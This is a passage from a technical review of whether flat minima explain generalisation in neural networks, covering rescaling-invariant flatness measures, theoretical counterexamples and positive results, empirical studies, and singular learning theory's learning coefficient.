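Dinh and colleagues also make a more general objection, which doesn't rely on a symmetry. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − 1)², with a curvature of 1 at its minimum. If we write θ as η³ and treat η as the parameter, the curvature at the same minimum is 9. Any measure of flatness depends on how we choose to measure distance between networks.

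### Measures that rescaling can't change

One repair is to change each weight in proportion to its size. Neyshabur and colleagues already used noise of this kind, and researchers now call the resulting measures adaptive sharpness. An averaged version replaces the trace by

Σⱼ wⱼ² Hⱼⱼ.

If rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, the curvature in its direction becomes a hundred times smaller, so the curvature multiplied by the square of the weight stays the same. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) derives a related scale-invariant definition of flatness from a PAC-Bayes bound.

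Relative flatness, introduced by Petzka and colleagues in 2021, multiplies the curvature of one layer by the scale of that layer's weights. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, extend it to convolutional networks and explain the reasoning behind it. Split the network into a part that computes features h and a final part that multiplies them by a weight matrix W. Enlarging every feature by 1 per cent has the same effect on the output as enlarging every weight in W by 1 per cent. More generally, for any matrix A,

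W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h.

A final layer that tolerates changes in its weights therefore also tolerates changes in the features it receives. This helps on new examples if their features are close to those of training examples and nearby features have the same label. Flatness alone can't ensure these two conditions, which concern the data and the features, and rescaling doesn't affect them.

A third repair removes the symmetry before measuring curvature. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all parameter settings connected by a symmetry as a single point in a new space, the quotient. In the example, each point of the quotient is a value of m = ab, and the loss is ½(m − 1)². If we measure distance by m, the loss has curvature 1 whichever copy of the network we started from.

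| Measure | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness of the second layer | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature on the quotient | 1 | 1 |

The general objection about coordinates still applies to these repairs. Miyagawa has to choose a way of measuring distance on the quotient, and a different choice would give different curvature values. For example, doubling all the distances would divide the curvature by four.

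A flatness measure that is unchanged by one symmetry can still change under another. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix therefore leaves all the predictions unchanged. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that exact relative flatness is also unchanged, but that the simpler upper bound researchers use in its place can grow without limit. For example, with two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and weights of 1 and −1, exact relative flatness and its upper bound are both about 0.42. Adding 10 to each weight leaves the exact value the same but raises the upper bound to about 42.

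Opazo repairs the upper bound by subtracting the average row from every row before calculating the bound. This correction matters for experiments that train networks to lower or raise the measure. Without it, two copies of the same network can receive different updates to their predictions, so the experiment partly tests an arbitrary choice of weights.

### From stable training to low error

A flatness measure that is unaffected by rescaling still needs an argument connecting it to generalisation. Miyagawa gives one in three steps, adapting earlier work by Ma and Ying to the quotient. The argument covers single-output networks that fit their training data exactly under squared error, and it starts from stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of training examples.

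The central quantity, F, is the trace of the Hessian on the quotient. Miyagawa calls it quotient flatness, although a higher value means a sharper minimum. Let gᵢ be the gradient, on the quotient, of the network's output for example i. Because the network fits every example exactly, F is the average of ‖gᵢ‖² over the training set.

**From stability to flatness.** Suppose training has reached a minimum and something displaces the parameters slightly. To a first approximation, one step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by I − ηA, where I is the identity matrix and A is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the batch. Miyagawa assumes that the expected squared displacement doesn't grow, whatever its direction. Adding this condition up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives

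η E[tr A²] ≤ 2 E[tr A].

The right-hand side is 2F. For a batch of B examples drawn at random with replacement, E[tr A²] is at least F²/B. Therefore

F ≤ 2B/η.

With a learning rate of 0.1, F is at most 20 for batches of one example and at most 640 for batches of 32. Smaller batches and higher learning rates therefore rule out sharper minima.

The theorem's main extra assumption is that the steps take place on the quotient. Ordinary training moves the raw weights, and its stability depends on their scale. In the example, gradient descent on a and b with a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only if a² + b² is at most 20. It can settle at a = b = 1 but not at a = 10 and b = 0.1, whereas descent on the quotient is equally stable at both. So the theorem doesn't directly describe ordinary training. The dependence on scale also weakens the rescaling counterexample in practice, since training may never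 settle at the sharpest copies of a function.

**From flatness to smoothness.** A function is smooth here if small changes to the input change the output only a little. The link is that the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, so the output responds in related ways to a change in W₁ and a change in x. If v is the gradient of the output with respect to W₁x, the gradient for the weights has length ‖v‖‖x‖, and the gradient for the input has length at most ‖W₁‖‖v‖. Miyagawa concludes that

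average squared input gradient ≤ (Λ²C²/ρ²) F,

where the average is over the training inputs, Λ is the size of W₁ (the most it can stretch a vector) and ρ is the length of the shortest training input. This step requires a first layer of the right form and no training input equal to zero. It also assumes that a constant C limits how much larger the gradient for W₁ can be than the gradient on the quotient.

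**From smoothness to generalisation.** The last step requires new inputs to fall near training inputs. Apart from a share δ of them, every new input must lie within a distance ε of a training example, and no example's neighbourhood may contain more than ν/n of the probability. The true function must change by at most L per unit of distance, and the network must be exactly linear, apart from a constant, within each neighbourhood. Finally, neither function may exceed M in absolute value. The expected squared error on new inputs is then at most

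2νε²(Λ²C²F/ρ² + L²) + 4M²δ.

The network and the true function agree at each training input, and neither can change much within a distance of ε of that input.

Miyagawa tested the final bound on small ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. All 28 networks that reached a nearly exact fit satisfied it. But the test inputs all came from within 0.15 of a training input, so the covering condition held by design. If inputs were spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, meeting the condition with this radius would take at least 124 examples in four dimensions and about 29 billion in twenty. Although modular networks can avoid exponential growth, the covering condition still requires the number of examples to grow exponentially with dimension.

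The bound on F from stability is also too loose to help in this experiment. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all 25 examples in each batch, 2B/η is 500. If the constant in front of F takes its median value in the experiment, 6, the limit on the squared error is at least 135. Neither function exceeded about 0.49 in absolute value, so the squared error could never have been above 0.96. The useful predictions came from measuring F in the trained networks.

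More fundamentally, the conditions in the last step are strong enough for a lookup table to succeed. Suppose the table answers each new input with the recorded answer for the nearest training example. Within the covered region, the true function differs from that answer by at most Lε, so the expected squared error is at most L²ε² + 4M²δ. This bound is lower than Miyagawa's bound for the network, and it doesn't involve flatness. The theorem therefore shows how flatness can stop a network's output from varying erratically between nearby training examples, but not why a network would generalise better than a table. It also doesn't cover an unseen combination such as the blue cube, unless the photograph is close to one in the training set.

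## Do the flattest solutions generalise?

Rescaling can't reduce a bad network's sharpness below a certain level, so a one-sided version of the flatness hypothesis might still be true, in which the flattest interpolators always generalise but sharp ones may or may not. Whether it is true depends on the network's design and the data.

### One task, four networks

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the one-sided claim on a small task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs, and the flattest interpolators are those with the smallest Hessian trace. Wen and colleagues also trained the networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), Foret and colleagues' method of searching for flat regions,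 using d = 30 and 100 training examples.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest interpolators generalise? | Did networks trained with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Biases are enough to let a network memorise, because they set the neurons' thresholds. If a training example is a list of 30 values, each +1 or −1, a neuron can use the same list as its weights. The weighted sum is then 30 for that example and at most 28 for any other input, so a threshold of 29 makes the neuron respond only to that example. A hundred such neurons can store a hundred examples, and the network then outputs zero for the more than one billion other possible inputs.

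This memoriser is as flat as any interpolator can be. Suppose that one neuron is active for a given input, with activity h and outgoing weight a. To give the right answer, ah must be 1 or −1. The trace is twice the average of

h² + 31a²,

where 31 counts the 30 inputs and the bias. The lowest possible value of this sum is 2√31, at h ≈ 2.36, which makes the trace about 22.3. Wen and colleagues prove that no interpolator has a lower trace, even if several neurons are active at once. The memoriser reaches this minimum if we scale its weights so that each neuron has an activity of 2.36 on its own example.

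A network that has learned the rule reaches the same minimum. It needs four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs, and again exactly one neuron is active for each input. Both networks have the same trace because it depends on the activities and outgoing weights at the training examples, not on how many other inputs would activate the same neuron.

Removing the biases rules out this kind of memoriser. Without a bias, a neuron responds to exactly one of any two opposite inputs, x and −x, unless its weighted sum is zero for both, so it can't respond to only one input out of a billion. Wen and colleagues prove that once n exceeds roughly d log d, all the flattest interpolators have an expected squared error of at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner with fixed features would need on the order of d² examples. The proof shows that the flattest interpolators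 have small weights, then bounds the error of all networks with weights that small at once.

Simplified batch normalisation divides each neuron's output by its root-mean-square value over the training set, then multiplies it by an adjustable gain. When the hidden weights are large, the lowest trace a network can reach is proportional to the sum, over its neurons, of the gain times the size of the outgoing weight. Suppose a network memorises the training set with 100 neurons, each active on one example in 100. Each neuron has a normalised output of 10 when active, so the product of its gain and outgoing weight must be 0.1 to contribute 1 to the network's output, and the 100 products add up to 10. If a network instead uses four neurons, each active on a quarter of the examples, the normalised output is 2, each product must be 0.5, and the four products add up to 2. The memorising network is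 therefore about five times as sharp. The theorem for this design assumes a specially arranged training set, but networks trained with SAM learned the rule without one.

Simplified layer normalisation instead divides the hidden layer's activity by its length, separately for each input. Both networks have one active neuron per input, so this affects them equally, and the memoriser is again among the flattest solutions. Yet with this normalisation, SAM found networks that generalised almost perfectly. With ordinary biases, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), but they generalised much worse, and test performance deteriorated further after 4,000 passes through the data. In theory, the memoriser is among the flattest solutions in both designs, so something other than the trace must determine which of the equally flat solutions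 SAM finds.

### A flat failure in a convex problem

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) finds similar failures in smooth convex problems, where every local minimum is a global minimum, so these failures don't depend on the complicated loss of a neural network. The paper also uses a much stricter definition of flatness, under which the training loss must stay at exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

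For ten training examples, their construction has 1,025 parameters. Each example is a random list of 1,024 zeros and ones that switches each of the first 1,024 parameters on or off. The last parameter is always on. Let L be the length of the parameter vector, counting only the parameters that are on. The loss is zero if L is at most ρ, and ½(L − ρ)² otherwise.

Each of the first 1,024 parameters has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being off in all ten examples, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is off in all ten. If we set such a parameter to 1 and the others to zero, the training loss is zero and stays zero for any change smaller than ρ. But the parameter is on in half of all new examples, so with ρ = 0.1 the population loss is about 0.2. If we instead set the last parameter to ρ and the others to zero, the minimum is sharp, because any increase in that parameter raises the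 loss, but the loss is zero on every possible example.

The same problem also has flat minima that generalise, such as the one with every parameter at zero. A method that searches for flatness might still find those, so Schliserman and colleagues analysed two such methods. One takes gradient steps on the worst loss within a radius r of the current parameters. In a problem that they designed for it, this method takes a step of length η(r − ρ) towards a bad solution in each of T perpendicular directions, where η is the learning rate. After T steps it has moved a total distance of

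η(r − ρ)√T.

With 10,000 steps and a radius that exceeds ρ by 0.01, this distance equals η. With such a small excess, the method can still converge to a flat minimum, but the population loss there can stay above a fixed positive value however many training examples are used. Ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally in this setting.

SAM is an approximation that takes less compute and looks for the worst nearby loss only in the direction of the current gradient. It can fail in the same way, and it can also stop just inside the edge of a flat region, where the gradient is zero and nothing moves the parameters towards the middle. A small change to the parameters can then still raise the loss.

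These are worst-case results, as Schliserman and colleagues stress. They depend on particular losses and learning rates, and the number of parameters has to grow exponentially with the number of examples. With 30 examples, the first construction needs more than a billion parameters. It is unknown whether all the flat minima can fail to generalise in a convex problem of this kind.

### Gaussian inputs

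*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) gives the most general positive result. There are d independent Gaussian inputs and n = d examples, and the right answer depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. The network has one hidden layer, no biases and at least n neurons. Multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α^c, where c is 1 for a ReLU and 2 for a neuron that squares its input.

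They first remove the effect of rescaling. Suppose that a ReLU has hidden weights of length 1 and outgoing weight a. If we multiply the hidden weights by α and divide a by α, the neuron contributes about

α²/2 + a²d/(2α²)

to the trace, when the loss is half the squared error. The best choice of α reduces this to |a|√d. The lowest trace that rescaling can reach is therefore about √d times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights.

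Moderate outgoing weights are enough if the hidden weights point in the directions that determine the answer. If they point in unrelated directions, the network has to fit the answers as though they were noise, which takes much larger outgoing weights. Vardhan and colleagues define a class of bad interpolators whose hidden weights are nearly perpendicular to all the relevant directions. They prove that, whatever rescaling we apply, these networks are sharper than the flattest possible ones by a factor of at least n^(c/(c+1)), up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of examples. Ignoring those constants and logarithms, the factor for 10,000 examples is 100 for ReLUs (c = 1) and about 460 for squaring neurons (c = 2).

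Their second theorem covers tasks in which the answer is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction in the input. It states that if the labels have little noise and a small network can closely approximate the right answer, the flattest interpolators generalise, with an excess loss that shrinks at best like 1/√n. These conditions are demanding. With 10,000 examples, 20,000 neurons and right answers of typical size about 1, the noise must have a standard deviation below about 0.00007 for any guarantee, and below about 0.0000007 for the best rate, up to constants.

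This theorem also does not show that every flattest interpolator generalises. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold with high probability for a single network, not for all the flattest networks at once. Their proofs treat the hidden weights as fixed before the training examples are drawn, but training uses those examples to choose the hidden weights.

For ReLUs, the stronger claim is false when n = d. The training inputs are then linearly independent, so for each example we can find hidden weights whose weighted sum is positive on that example and negative on all the others. This gives a memoriser that needs no biases. Suppose that d = n = 10,000 and the right answer is the output of a single ReLU with hidden weights of length 1. A network with only this ReLU has a trace of about 100 at its flattest. The memoriser can have a trace of about 80, the lowest possible for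 any interpolator, but its average output on new inputs is at least 16, while the average right answer is 0.4.

The positive and negative theorems are therefore compatible. The positive one applies to hidden weights chosen without seeing the examples, whereas a memoriser's hidden weights depend on the examples. Wen and colleagues' theorem for networks without biases covers all the flattest interpolators, but it requires more than d examples, which rules out this construction. The convex counterexample uses a different loss.

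Vardhan and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They point out that Wen and colleagues' memorisers require every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing them all, and argue that this is unlikely for Gaussian inputs. But linearly independent points are always corners of that shape, so Gaussian inputs don't rule out the memorisers. Vardhan and colleagues also sketch an extension of their results to networks with biases, but the extension doesn't cover ReLUs.

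Their experiments follow the theorems closely. They drew 5,000 hidden neurons at random with a chosen degree of alignment to the relevant directions, and calculated the output weights that made the network as flat as possible. When the answer depended on five directions, better-aligned networks were both flatter and more accurate for every type of neuron they tested. When it depended on one direction, the link was poor for ReLUs. On a task that such a network can't approximate well, the flattest solution had a high loss. Because they never trained the hidden weights, these experiments also don't test whether training could find a flat memoriser.

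### Measurements on trained networks

Early experiments often found that flatter networks generalised better. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested this on a range of modern networks, using measures of sharpness that don't change when the weights are rescaled. According to Vardhan and colleagues, these measures correlated strongly with generalisation only for certain combinations of architecture and dataset.

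Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) later found, in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, that networks that performed better often had much sharper minima. They trained image classifiers with and without common forms of regularisation. In each of ten runs, they used the same initial weights and data order for every condition. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. A higher value of the relative flatness measure means a sharper minimum.

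| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| Randomly altered images | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Randomly altered images and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were over 140 times as sharp as the least accurate ones. A second measure that is insensitive to rescaling, the Fisher–Rao norm, followed a similar pattern. One exception was on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, where SAM alone made the networks both more accurate and slightly flatter by the Fisher–Rao norm.

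In a smaller experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. All the networks classified new points perfectly, but those trained on circles that were closer together were sharper. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects how complex or tightly constrained the learned function is, rather than whether it generalises.

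The networks without regularisation may be flatter partly because they are overconfident. With the usual classification loss, curvature falls as a network becomes more confident in the training labels. For two classes, the curvature with respect to the difference in scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This is 0.0475 at p = 0.95 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. The networks without regularisation classified practically all their training images correctly, compared with about 98 per cent for the most accurate networks. The experiment still shows that low sharpness is a poor guide for comparing networks from different training methods, but a comparison at equal training loss would reveal more about the shape of the minima.

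Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of data instead. They trained one network on 60 handwritten digits and another on 60,000, which gave test accuracies of about 68 and 98 per cent. Both networks fit the 60 digits, so both are minima of the same small-data loss. They measured the volume of each minimum by moving the parameters in 500 random directions until this loss exceeded 0.1. The network trained on 60,000 digits had the smaller volume, so it was the sharper minimum even though it generalised better.

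This is a counterexample to the claim that the flatter of two minima generalises better. But training on 60 digits never finds the sharper network, so the result is weak evidence about the networks that training does find. When Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data in different ways, the flatter ones tended to do better, and SAM gave larger volumes and modest gains in accuracy. Networks also trained on wrongly labelled digits had small volumes and generalised poorly. Most sharp minima therefore seem to generalise poorly, even though some generalise better than any flat minimum that training finds. More data removes the flat solutions that generalise poorly, because they no longer fit the training set.

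The evidence also conflicts on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that Han and colleagues (2025) prevented relative flatness from improving during training, found that this hindered the network's shift from memorising to generalising, and argued that relative flatness is therefore necessary for generalisation. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the constraint may also have interfered with learning in other ways.

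Fan and colleagues measured flatness by volume and found the opposite trend. They trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97 and extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes. The volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply, so the networks moved from a flat minimum to a sharp one. Both findings can be correct, because relative flatness concerns a single layer, whereas the volume depends on every parameter. A layer can become flatter while the region around the whole network shrinks. But neither finding supports a general claim that grokking requires flatness, because the trend depends on how flatness is measured.

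### Why flatness needs further assumptions

A better measure can't solve this problem for all networks and tasks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues asked whether any formula could accurately estimate a network's population loss from the network and its training set. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population loss for every training algorithm and every source of data.

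The earlier task of marking a hundred combinations "keep" or "discard" shows why this is impossible for a flexible enough network. Suppose a network has fitted the marks of fifty combinations. If the marks on the other fifty all agree with the network, its error over all hundred is zero. If coin tosses decided them, the network gets about half of them wrong and its error over all hundred is about 25 per cent. The network and the training set are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only these two things gives the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of the cases.

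The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues extends this argument. Let D be the VC dimension of a family of networks, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If there are at most D/2 training examples, every estimate of generalisation error calculated from the network and the training set is wrong by about one eighth or more for a large share of the possible combinations of algorithm and data. This includes any formula based on the trace, relative flatness or volume. A bound that always holds must be high enough to cover cases where the network generalises badly, so it is loose when the network generalises well.

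The estimate could also take the training algorithm into account. If we know that an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same network, the training loss is a good estimate of the population loss. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its error can be estimated. They illustrate it with parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so an algorithm that returns a parity function has an error of either 0 or 50 per cent. With fewer examples than input bits, several parity functions can fit the data, and an algorithm that reliably learns some of them must be wrong about others. They prove that, for a natural class of such algorithms, no estimate can reliably come within 25 percentage points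 of the true error for every parity function, even with a full description of the algorithm.

These theorems don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their results cover. Testing the network on fresh examples requires none of these assumptions and gives an accurate estimate of how well it generalises, but doesn't explain why it generalises.

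A tight bound for such flexible networks therefore has to exclude some cases. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that it should specify either the kinds of data for which it is tight, or properties that prevent the algorithm from learning the troublesome sets of functions. The successful theorem of Wen and colleagues is specific in this way. It applies to one parity function, the product of two signs, with inputs drawn evenly from all the combinations of signs and networks without biases. It fails when biases are added.

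## Does the learning coefficient measure breadth better than curvature?

Curvature is a good measure of a minimum's breadth only if the loss rises from it like a parabola. In neural networks it often doesn't, because many parameter settings compute the same function. The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It measures how fast the volume of parameter settings with loss below a threshold shrinks as we lower that threshold.

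### Volumes instead of second derivatives

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings whose population loss is within ε of its minimum. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, C is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a whole number. If m = 1, the logarithm disappears. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the proof, which changes variables until the loss becomes a product of powers.

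If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w², the values of w that keep the loss within ε of its minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, then V = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Lowering ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the region 100 times narrower for w² but only 10 times narrower for w⁴. Curvature can't distinguish w⁴ from w⁶ (where λ = 1/6) or from a loss that doesn't depend on w at all (where λ = 0), because the second derivative at w = 0 is zero in all three cases.

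If each of d parameters adds its own squared term to the loss, λ = d/2. A parameter with no effect adds nothing to λ, so 2λ works as an effective parameter count. The number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues doesn't always give the same count. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is always zero, so the loss is a²b². At a = b = 0 every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has no nonzero eigenvalues, but λ = 1/2 (with m = 2), which gives an effective count of 1.

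Rescaling also leaves the learning coefficient unchanged. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two fixed positive numbers. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that this changes C but not the exponent λ. If the same network is instead meant to return its input unchanged, λ is 1/2 at every setting with ab = 1, however sharp rescaling has made the minimum.

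Because of this invariance, λ ignores differences in ordinary curvature. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, although the region where the loss stays below any given threshold is ten times as wide for w². The learning coefficient is better than curvature at comparing degrees of degeneracy, but it can't rank the breadth of two minima that are both shaped like parabolas.

### Which threshold?

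The definition takes ε to zero, and this can give a misleading answer about the thresholds that matter in practice. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the problem with the loss

c²w² + w⁴,

where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. Well below a threshold of c⁴ the squared term dominates, and well above it the fourth power does. If we define λ(ε) as the slope of log V against log ε at a given threshold, the exact result is

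λ(ε) = ¼ [1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)].

With c = 0.1, this is 0.495 at ε = 10⁻⁶, 0.36 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.26 at 10⁻². Bushnaq and colleagues give the crossover as c^(1/4), which would be 0.56 here, but the correct value is about c⁴, or 0.0001.

The strict coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero c, however small. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose using λ(ε) at a finite threshold, though they leave open how to choose it. They also suggest replacing the loss with the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original trained network. Otherwise the volume may include networks that compute different functions with the same average loss.

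### What Watanabe proved

Watanabe's theorems concern a Bayesian learner, which takes a weighted average of every network's predictions instead of settling on one network. The weights start as a prior distribution over all parameter settings. After each example, the learner multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that setting gave to the correct answer.

The learning coefficient enters because n examples reduce the weight of a setting by a factor of roughly e^(−nK), where K is its excess population loss. Settings with K well above 1/n have almost no weight left, so the surviving share of the prior is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to all n answers together. If L₀ is the lowest possible population loss, the expected free energy is

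F(n) ≈ nL₀ + λ log n,

without the smaller terms. The expected loss on the next example is F(n + 1) − F(n), so

expected population loss ≈ L₀ + λ/n.

With 1,000 parameters that all matter, λ = 500, and the excess loss after 100,000 examples is about 0.005. If degeneracy reduces λ to 20, the excess loss falls to about 0.0002.

The theory therefore gives breadth a precise role, but it doesn't make the broadest region the best one. Suppose region A contains a perfect predictor and has λ = 50, while region B has a lowest loss of 0.01 and λ = 20. By the formulas above, A predicts better once there are more than 3,000 examples. But the learner weights regions by their free energy, which is lower for B until there are about 31,000 examples. Between 3,000 and 31,000 examples, the learner therefore puts most of its weight on B, the broader region, even though A predicts better.

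These results assume that the training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same source, and that the number of training examples goes to infinity. The loss must be analytic, which it generally isn't for networks with ReLUs, although smooth functions can approximate ReLUs. All the best parameter settings must make the same predictions, and the variance of the excess loss on individual examples must shrink along with its average. Both conditions hold if some setting of the network matches the true source exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable these conditions are for real data. Watanabe notes that in such models the single best-fitting setting has a higher population loss than the Bayesian average, so the λ/n result doesn't carry over to one trained network.

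Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound the average excess loss of a similar learner without assuming unlimited data. With a chosen level of confidence, the loss is at most a multiple of (λ log n + constant)/n. For ReLU networks, they use an earlier result that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the right answer. If a network with ten inputs, five hidden neurons and one output (61 parameters) is enough, λ is at most 30.5 however large the trained network is. The constant doesn't depend on n, but it may depend on the size of the trained network. In their related theorem about matrices, the corresponding constant grows with the size of the matrices, so the guarantee may still require a lot of data.

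### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues define a local coefficient, which counts only the parameters near a particular minimum w*, and estimate it by sampling. Their method draws settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where Lₙ is the training loss, β controls how strongly the loss matters, and γ keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is

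λ̂ = nβ [average Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)].

In one dimension, with γ = 0, this gives exactly 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The recommended value of β, 1/log n, comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step of stochastic gradient descent.

The estimator was accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the exact coefficients are known. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, there were no exact values to compare with. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimates and raised test accuracy. This fits the theory, but each change to training could have affected the estimates and the accuracy separately.

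Later tests found larger errors. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) compares SGLD estimates with exact values and finds the estimates too low in every case. In one series, the error grew from 9.7 per cent in the shallowest model to 75.2 per cent in the deepest. The experiment used one fixed set of sampling settings, and better settings might have reduced the errors. But good settings are hard to choose without an exact value to check against, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that general formulas are still largely unknown even for networks with one hidden layer.

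*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing β. A larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum and reduces bias, but makes the estimate noisier. If nβ is too small, the samples can drift into a different region. For models with billions of parameters, researchers still adjust such settings by hand, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the limit by measuring the local volume at a finite threshold, which takes far fewer samples.

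### Compression as a check

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared estimates of the learning coefficient λ with how coarsely they could round a network's weights, which is easier to measure. They first proved a theorem about transmitting n examples by describing a model and then using it to encode the data. If the model can represent the true source, there is a code of this kind whose length exceeds the best possible by about λ log n. This extends Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea that broad minima take fewer digits to describe.

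Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints saved during training, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient, with R² values of at least 0.98. The relation was less clear when they added noise of a fixed size to every weight than when the noise was proportional to the weight, perhaps because the weights' sizes changed during training.

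The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates and the number of levels both tended to rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated. The argument connecting the theorem to rounding is also informal. It requires only that a rounding cell have no more volume than the low-loss region, which doesn't ensure that the cell fits inside. For example, suppose there are two parameters, the loss is w₁², and the tolerance ε is 0.0001. The argument then allows cells 0.1 wide, but rounding w₁ by half that width can raise the loss to 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance.

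The estimates were also implausibly small, in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They set nβ to 30 because the recommended temperature gave unstable results. At that setting, an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks had a loss about 3.3 higher than the trained one, which is far from the limit of small ε. In the c²w² + w⁴ example with c = 0.1, the same nβ would give an estimate of about 0.26 instead of the strict value of 0.5. The estimates may still rank checkpoints of one model correctly, which is how Urdshals and colleagues use them.

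### A bound without independent samples

Watanabe's formula applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives a bound on a Bayesian learner's error without assuming anything about where the inputs come from. The learner predicts yes-or-no labels one at a time and is told the correct label after each prediction. We measure its error in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

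Choose any reference network w* and any tolerance ε. Let C be the number of bits needed to locate the reference network in parameter space, meaning that a share 2^(−C) of the prior computes nearly the same function. "Nearly the same" means that the base-2 logarithm of every predicted probability is within ε of the reference network's, for every possible input. Then, over N labels,

learner's expected total error ≤ reference network's expected total error + Nε + C.

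The proof starts from the probability that the learner assigns to the whole sequence of labels, which is the average over the prior of the probabilities that the networks assign to it. Counting the probability as zero for every network that isn't close to the reference can only lower this average. Each remaining network assigns the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the reference network's probability, and these networks together make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior. The learner's probability is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the reference network's, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

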